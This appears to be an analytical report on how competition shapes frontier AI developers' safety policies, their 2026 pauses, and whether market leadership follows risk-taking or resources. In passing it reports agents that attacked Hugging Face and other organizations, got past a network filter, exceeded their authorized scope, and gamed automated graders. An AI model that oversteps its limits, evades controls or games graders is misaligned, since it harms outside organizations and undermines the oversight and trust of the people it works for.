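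| Effect | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | If either is true, Anthropic must delay as needed; if neither is, it may go ahead |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Public record of use | None apparent by November 2026 | In February 2026 Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" |

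The condition about rivals' safety is hard to meet because it covers every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable model. If there are five such competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is 33 percent. Anthropic must also have strong evidence that they all can, although it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. One secretive company could therefore keep the promise from taking effect, even if that company's precautions were excellent.

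Anthropic also commits to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's precaution if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could introduce it at similar cost. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's earlier, firmer pledge also had an exception. The company said in a footnote that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's later clause follows much the same reasoning. The 2026 policy made Anthropic's exception the default.

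Anthropic's practices may have changed less than its promises. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any of its existing precautions. It did move some future ones, such as security at the RAND SL4 level, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the old pledge. One revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause when no commitment requires it, and another let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, demand outside review of Risk Reports.

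### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition than OpenAI's. It recommends some precautions to the whole industry, because they do much less good if other companies do not adopt them, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar protocols. Internal safety councils review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous capability. The framework sets no fixed trigger for the condition and does not specifically require Google to identify a particular rival first or disclose that it has withheld a precaution for this reason, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had ever done so.

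Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, sets thresholds based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta's model is no longer unique, so a threshold could become harder to reach without any change to Meta's policy.

xAI took another approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which sets numerical limits for release. For example, a model should comply with fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests. That limit does not move when a rival relaxes. It is only as strict as the test, however, and xAI can change the number.

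### The case for such clauses and the case against

Companies defend these clauses by arguing that one developer's restraint adds little safety if the others carry on. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation.

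The argument holds for weakest-link risks, such as help with a biological weapon when anyone can download a model without safeguards, but not for harm that comes from the developer's own conduct. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face with better containment, however little its rivals spent on theirs. A policy that lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's are lax should therefore at least distinguish between these two kinds of risk. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase would do this if the company applied it strictly.

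Critics reply that such clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, was among those who criticized OpenAI's clause. Being slightly more careful than a very reckless competitor is little comfort. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi makes a related point about judging companies against one another: "Reality does not grade on a curve." A company judging a rival's safeguards also has a conflict of interest, because it gains commercially if it finds them inadequate.

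Polborn's model supports an argument for such clauses that the companies have not emphasized, which is that a believable threat to match a reckless rival could restrain it. In the model, a reckless player that moves first holds back because it expects the careful player to match it. OpenAI's clause is poorly suited to this purpose because the company promises to remain more protective than its rival, so a reckless rival would keep part of its advantage. The threat would also have no effect on a company that did not think it was taking a risk.

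Anthropic's version relies on reassurance. Its promise gives competitors a reason to adopt strong safety measures if they would rather be careful together than race, and if they believe Anthropic would keep its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its earlier promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. If he is right, the company corrected an error, but its competitors still saw it withdraw its most important safety promise under competitive pressure, and they have to decide how much to rely on the next one.

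## What happened when AI developers slowed down in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or stopped some training for safety reasons. These episodes give some idea of what a developer loses by slowing down and whether its rivals follow.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | None known |
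| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer, disclosed August 31 | Anthropic | Some riskier training environments | Several weeks | Followed break-ins by its own models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents evading controls |
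| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November | Poor results in internal tests |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks well.

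### The cost of withholding Mythos

In April Anthropic gave only a restricted group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" over rivals.

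Amodei's estimate is one of the few that measure how much of a lead a developer loses by being cautious, but he made it months later and had an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices. Caution did not obviously hurt the company's revenue, which rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone.

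A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so four months without a general release may delay development less than a much shorter pause in training. Withholding a model protects the public mainly from misuse by customers, and does little about accidents inside the company.

### OpenAI's pauses

The attack on Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models nearing release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI later said that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Outsiders cannot work out how much the pause delayed Astra because they do not know when it would otherwise have been released.

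Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organizations during tests, so it had its own reason to stop and may not have been following another company's example.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. By September 25 it had stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, except for work it had exempted. Two news agencies described the pause as a reaction to OpenAI's own failures. Press Trust of India traced it to September 20, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

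OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In *AI #188*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise attributes the decision to alignment failures. Few businesses want an agent that does things they have not authorized, so OpenAI might have withheld this model even if it cared only about sales.

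OpenAI still released a new model at about the same time, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as close to Astra in quality at a much lower price. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 26. That release came less than two months after the news that OpenAI had shelved the model's predecessor.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google did not slow its releases. It announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, just after OpenAI's pause, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That piece is a partisan repost and a weak source for the exact count. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz describes early feedback on Neon as remarkably positive.

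Google's releases show that one leading developer's pause did not stop the others. They are not good evidence that Google took advantage of OpenAI's pause, because a model announced five days after the pause must have been in development long before it. Frequent releases also do not show that Google is less careful, since it may have tested its models thoroughly and had no comparable accident to deal with.

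Anthropic kept releasing models too. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that the Washington Post noticed the contrast between the companies' statements and their releases.

Rivals did copy one precaution. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced at least some form of the arrangement by early December. Evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing problems, but a company can give them this access without delaying a model. In 2026 this kind of precaution spread more readily than delays did.

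If developers strongly matched their rivals' pace, OpenAI should have ended its September pause early because Google was releasing models. There is no direct sign that this happened, and it could be a coincidence that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared around the same time as Neon.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. No security incident had prompted the decision, and he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the resulting delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced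 AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had already moved dozens of technical staff who had mostly worked on training and running models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, also reports that Anthropic has built tightly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of this work serves Anthropic's commercial interests by making its models and trade secrets harder to steal.

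Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a 12-month lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all that progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about as much progress as it had made in 12 weeks at the earlier rate.

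The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Pretraining might also have been delayed for ordinary technical reasons. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the safety work is finished.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, provides some corroboration. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something.

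The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before Google released Neon, and Anthropic did not reverse it afterwards. In November, Anthropic cited neither of the conditions under which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises a delay. If the delay is genuine, it is evidence against the strict claim that a careful developer must match its rivals, though six weeks is a modest test.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can work on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same.

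How much research time a developer loses during that wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would let researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the developer loses 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the developer loses seven days. Over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, the loss would be 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. The rule therefore slows a developer most when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when a rival without such a rule would gain most.

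### Calls for everyone to slow down

Developers had been discussing a common limit for months before November. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies circulated an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the personal blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a supporter who missed the chance to sign explained the concern that the two leading companies may rush even if society needs time to adjust, because they have to compete for customers and earn enough to justify their valuations. If this is right, commercial pressure would push even two equally careful companies to hurry.

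Amodei (2026) used the letter's name for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says he changed his mind about the speed of development because AI had begun to accelerate its own improvement and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, whereas he argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a pause.

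Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second is meant to let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, but Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support.

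Altman replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In his view, a company can slow down when it needs to without an agreement, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic give this view some support.

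Critics questioned the motives behind the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would help a leader keep its position. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but he gives up less by supporting a common limit than the head of a trailing company would. Hassabis's support is stronger evidence of concern about the danger if Google was behind in September, as Alberto thought, although Google then released its Gemini 4 models.

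### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, the models typically gave the correct next piece probabilities of about 37 and 40 percent. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems the company had set them. Pachocki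 expects another set of major new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, or around 50 percent.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that models divide text into pieces, called tokens, differently. Suppose one model predicts two consecutive tokens with probability 0.6 each, so its average score per token is 0.51. A second model treats the same text as one token and gives it probability 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). It predicts the text equally well, but its score is 1.02. Companies would need a common test that adjusts for such differences. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them.

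A more serious problem is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

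Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

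They also explain why OpenAI wants rivals to accept the same limits. They write that the company paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They do not quantify that cost or accuse any rival of being less careful; their complaint is about uncertainty. Uncertainty also keeps firms racing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. OpenAI published its perplexity scores, which gave competitors useful information, in the hope that they would do the same.

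The proposal does not yet offer much assurance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or provide a penalty. On the same day, Amodei called for legislation that would let regulators block dangerous models. He and OpenAI now describe much the same competitive problem, but unlike a voluntary agreement, a law with penalties would bind a developer that disagreed about the danger.

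### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, to close at $106.45, the Associated Press reported. The rise may mean that investors did not expect six weeks of restraint to do the company much harm, but they also had several other reasons to buy the shares that day.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations and reports of an upcoming announcement about encryption. The shares had been trading for only eleven days and were volatile. They had risen 24 percent between their November 25 low and the previous Friday's close, before Amodei published anything about the delay in his essay.

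The October prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month. For investors who had read it, only the additional detail and the proposed legislation, which might help Anthropic by slowing its rivals, were new on November 30. The rise in the share price therefore does not show how much investors valued caution, how much they expected regulation to help Anthropic, and how much they simply wanted shares in a newly listed company.

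A share price reflects investors' forecasts of profits. Evidence of selection would come from how customers, employees and lenders act over the months when a developer is holding back, and Anthropic's delay had barely begun by early December.

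## Whether AI market leadership follows risk-taking or resources and talent

If competition selects for recklessness, the leading AI companies should be the ones that accept the most risk. A simpler explanation for their lead is that they have more computing power, money, data and good researchers, and easier access to customers.

If developers gain the lead by taking risks, the less cautious of two equally well-equipped developers should pull ahead, and a developer that becomes more cautious should lose ground. If they gain it through resources, the best-equipped developers should lead however cautious they are, and a reckless company that is short of chips should trail.

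The effects of risk-taking are hard to separate from those of resources and talent, because a company's resources partly reflect the risks it took earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google was holding back a similar product, and the customers OpenAI won helped it raise money for computing power. So even if rich companies lead the market in 2026, some of them may have become rich by taking risks.

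### Six developers compared

Two widely used indexes combine many capability tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index in November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The two models were level there, but Astra was three points behind Fable on the Artificial Analysis index (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Fable scored 65 on that index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Google was close behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index in October, level with Anthropic's second-best model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

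In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies' safety on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three companies, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives those of xAI and DeepSeek.

Revenue and computing power are harder to compare. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from *Anthropic revised S-1*, Financial Express' account of the company's updated prospectus, and quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figure comes from a September Axios report that relied on unnamed sources. The computing column mixes electrical capacity, planned spending and long-term contracts, so it indicates the companies' scale but can't be used to rank them.

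| Developer | Capability | Revenue | Computing power | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joint first on Epoch's index, November | Near $70bn a year (press report, unaudited) | About 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 (company figure) | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | Joint first on Epoch's index, November | $16.96bn in the third quarter, or $68bn a year (unaudited) | $895bn of commitments, nearly all for computing | 2.66 (C+) |
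| Google | Just behind the leaders, October | No separate figure for AI models | Parent company plans $195–205bn of capital spending in 2026 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Not among the leaders | No separate figure for AI models | One of four companies planning about $725bn of capital spending together in 2026 | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Claims to equal a model four points behind September's leader | About $15bn a year from renting computing power to Anthropic (reported, unaudited) | One data center of about 946 megawatts | 0.65 (F) |
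| DeepSeek | 39 on Artificial Analysis in September, when the leader had 58 | No reliable figure | Limited by American export controls | 0.47 (F) |

The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are too close to support a clear ranking. OpenAI's figure is a rate at one moment, while Anthropic's is an average over three months of growth, which slightly understates Anthropic's revenue rate at the end of September.

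Which model ranks first also depends on the test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's September model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software, 164 to 167. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but called it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable loses its lead on the Artificial Analysis index when run at a less expensive setting, where the leading models tie at 62.

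The gap between the top three companies and the other three is more reliable, and it doesn't fit the idea that taking risks puts a company ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three best safety scores and also appear to have the three most capable sets of models. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so two unrelated rankings would have the same top three one time in 20. But a link between the rankings wouldn't show that caution helps a company commercially, because rich companies can afford both better models and more safety staff.

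### xAI's data center

xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, is awkward for both explanations. Its Colossus 2 came first in Epoch AI's September ranking of operational AI data centers by power. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure that connects a model's crossing a danger threshold to the decision to release it. A developer with so much computing power and so few visible precautions ought to be ahead on either account.

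In August, xAI said its Grok 4.6 was about as intelligent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 9to5Mac reported. Lee gives Sol a score of 162, four points below September's leader, so xAI would be behind even if its claim were accurate. Mowshowitz thinks SpaceX should probably give up the race and sell its computing power to others.

A company can have the largest data center without having the most computing power. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, spread over several sites. That is about twice the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A new data center also takes time to produce a better model. xAI's position is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the company with the largest data center leads than against the broader resource explanation.

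SpaceX already sells computing power to a rival, Anthropic. Anthropic gets most of its capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish summary of CNBC's reporting. The State of AI, an industry guide, cites reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX, which has a failing safety grade, supplies Anthropic, which has the best grade, because Anthropic can make more money from the machines than SpaceX expects to. If the market selected for recklessness, resources would move from Anthropic to SpaceX instead.

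A careful developer can reach the front by renting computing power, but renting also makes caution more expensive and leaves the developer less free to stop. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of its computing costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. If it held a model back for four months, it would still owe SpaceX the full $5 billion due in that time. Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies it depends on sell competing models and could favour their own products in price or access to computing power. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists expected spending of up to $114.5 billion with Google alone through 2033.

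### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Anthropic has the best safety score, and there is no sign in these figures that it is losing customers to reckless developers.

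Anthropic may have grown for reasons other than its caution. Inter Capital, an investment firm promoting the company's prospects, cites surveys in which Claude has 42 to 54 percent of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21 percent for OpenAI. Even if those figures overstate Anthropic's share, programmers' preference for Claude is enough to explain a lot of revenue.

Anthropic's third quarter supports that reading. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, after growth of 132 and 144 percent in the two before, and that the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how Fable retains data. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not change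 comparably in those months, so revenue seems to have followed product quality.

Anthropic has also had no trouble raising money. It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might therefore pay less for its shares. The November version of its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion before fees at the middle of that range. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

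He also thinks the prospectus downplays the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors may have bought the shares expecting Anthropic to behave much like any other technology company, so their investment is weak evidence of whether they would pay for caution.

### DeepSeek under chip limits

DeepSeek has no published safety framework, and it releases models whose safeguards users can remove. It also faces American restrictions on buying advanced chips, which seem to matter more than they would if accepting risk were enough to win. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Flash is a lighter model than some of its competitors, so the true gap between the companies may be smaller.

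Chinese companies under similar restrictions perform differently. In a comparison published by Xiaomi, which has an interest in the result, its own open-weight model scored 46.3 and one from Z.ai scored 45, both ahead of DeepSeek. Z.ai also has a better safety grade than DeepSeek. Neither a shortage of chips nor a lack of precautions explains why DeepSeek trails them.

Skill may also make up for the chip limits more than the resource explanation implies. Despite those limits, DeepSeek's R1 performed close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in January 2025. But a developer can get that close partly by learning from what the leaders have shown to be possible, and it is much harder to overtake them that way.

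### Where researchers choose to work

Google and Meta can outspend Anthropic, but neither has a clear lead. Talent is the obvious missing resource, and caution might help a company attract it.

Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He describes asking each of them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can lead companies to match a more careful rival, which competition for customers may not do.

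Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who know Anthropic looks for people who share its values have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter in recruiting. Amodei is also describing people who accepted his offers. Those who went elsewhere for more money or computing power would give a different account.

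Data on job moves avoid some of that bias. The venture capital firm SignalFire, in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. But Anthropic was also growing quickly and had shares that might become very valuable, so these figures don't show how much its reputation for safety mattered.

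Some researchers have said they moved because of safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Departures like his can cause selection within companies as well as between them, because when the people most worried about risk leave, those who remain are less likely to object to the next early release.

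A reputation for caution can also lead staff to leave a company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto credits his resignation with helping to bring concern about AI safety into the mainstream. People who choose an employer for its caution are presumably the most likely to leave when they think it has stopped being cautious.

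Meta's hiring in 2025 suggests that a large budget for talent is not always enough to take the lead quickly. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several well-known researchers that summer, but more than a year later it was still not among the leaders. Perhaps it hired too few, or they needed more time.

The value of a hiring advantage may be changing. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, to roughly 5,300, and the company says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code that month. If models take over more of the work, computing power can substitute for engineers, and a developer will gain less from being the employer that careful people prefer.

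A better way to test Amodei's claim would be to track candidates who had offers from several developers and record the pay, shares and computing power in each offer. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, which allows a before-and-after comparison. If caution attracts researchers, fewer of these candidates should have chosen Anthropic after the change.

### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

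Customers have good reason to want a model that does what they asked and doesn't damage their systems. In surveys, business buyers report persistent problems with reliability and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Inter Capital claims that banks, law firms and hospitals choose Anthropic partly because they examine a supplier's governance before buying. This claim is plausible, though it comes from an investor's sales pitch rather than a survey of those customers.

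GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a highly capable model can still be poorly received. Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, goes beyond its task and aims for whatever an automated grader will reward. Most of the early feedback he collected was negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI needed to make its new models more pleasant to work with and said it would prioritize this in later releases. Safety researchers worry about the same behavior Mowshowitz describes, which they call misalignment, so customers and researchers want roughly the same thing here.

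Safeguards against misuse are different because they protect third parties, and customers mostly notice them when they go wrong. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 as blocking about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Anthropic evidently expected buyers to see this as an improvement, which suggests that the old safeguards were losing it business.

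The company also sells Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, to organizations that pass a verification check. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Verifying customers lets a developer keep strict safeguards for the general public without losing customers who have a legitimate need for dangerous capabilities. The developer therefore loses less business by being cautious, even without an agreement between rivals.

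Some precautions may drive customers away. The Information, which published Weinberg's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, has also reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic's products over fears about data. If Anthropic keeps customers' data to detect misuse, the companies with the most sensitive secrets have the most reason to object. A less careful rival could then win their business by monitoring less.

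A government can be an even more demanding customer. The Pentagon banned Anthropic after disagreements over AI safety, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an Agence France-Presse article published by NDTV. Anthropic did not refuse all military work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized it for doing too much. But the dispute shows that a buyer may punish a supplier for setting limits the buyer dislikes.

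Companies also gain less from caution when buyers cannot tell careful companies from reckless ones. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious accident involving any frontier developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company would then suffer from a rival's accident as well as bearing the cost of its own precautions. It would have a strong reason to want careful rivals, but a weaker one to spend money on being more careful than they are.

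Anthropic's careful practices did not visibly slow its November launches. Fable 5.2 came out eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra and nine days before Google completed its Gemini 4 range. However, launch dates do not show how long each company had a finished model before releasing it. A company with more computing power can also spend longer on tests and still launch first.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

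The safety scores mainly reflect what companies disclose. The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey that xAI and DeepSeek did not answer, so some of the gap between their scores and Anthropic's may reflect a difference in openness. eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to pressure companies through their reputations, but a company can reduce some of that pressure by publishing a longer document.

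The institute's own reviewers found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Anthropic's position at the top also needs qualifying, because a developer can guard its products better than anyone else and still accept a great deal of risk in what it chooses to build. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei calls the full version of this, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised".

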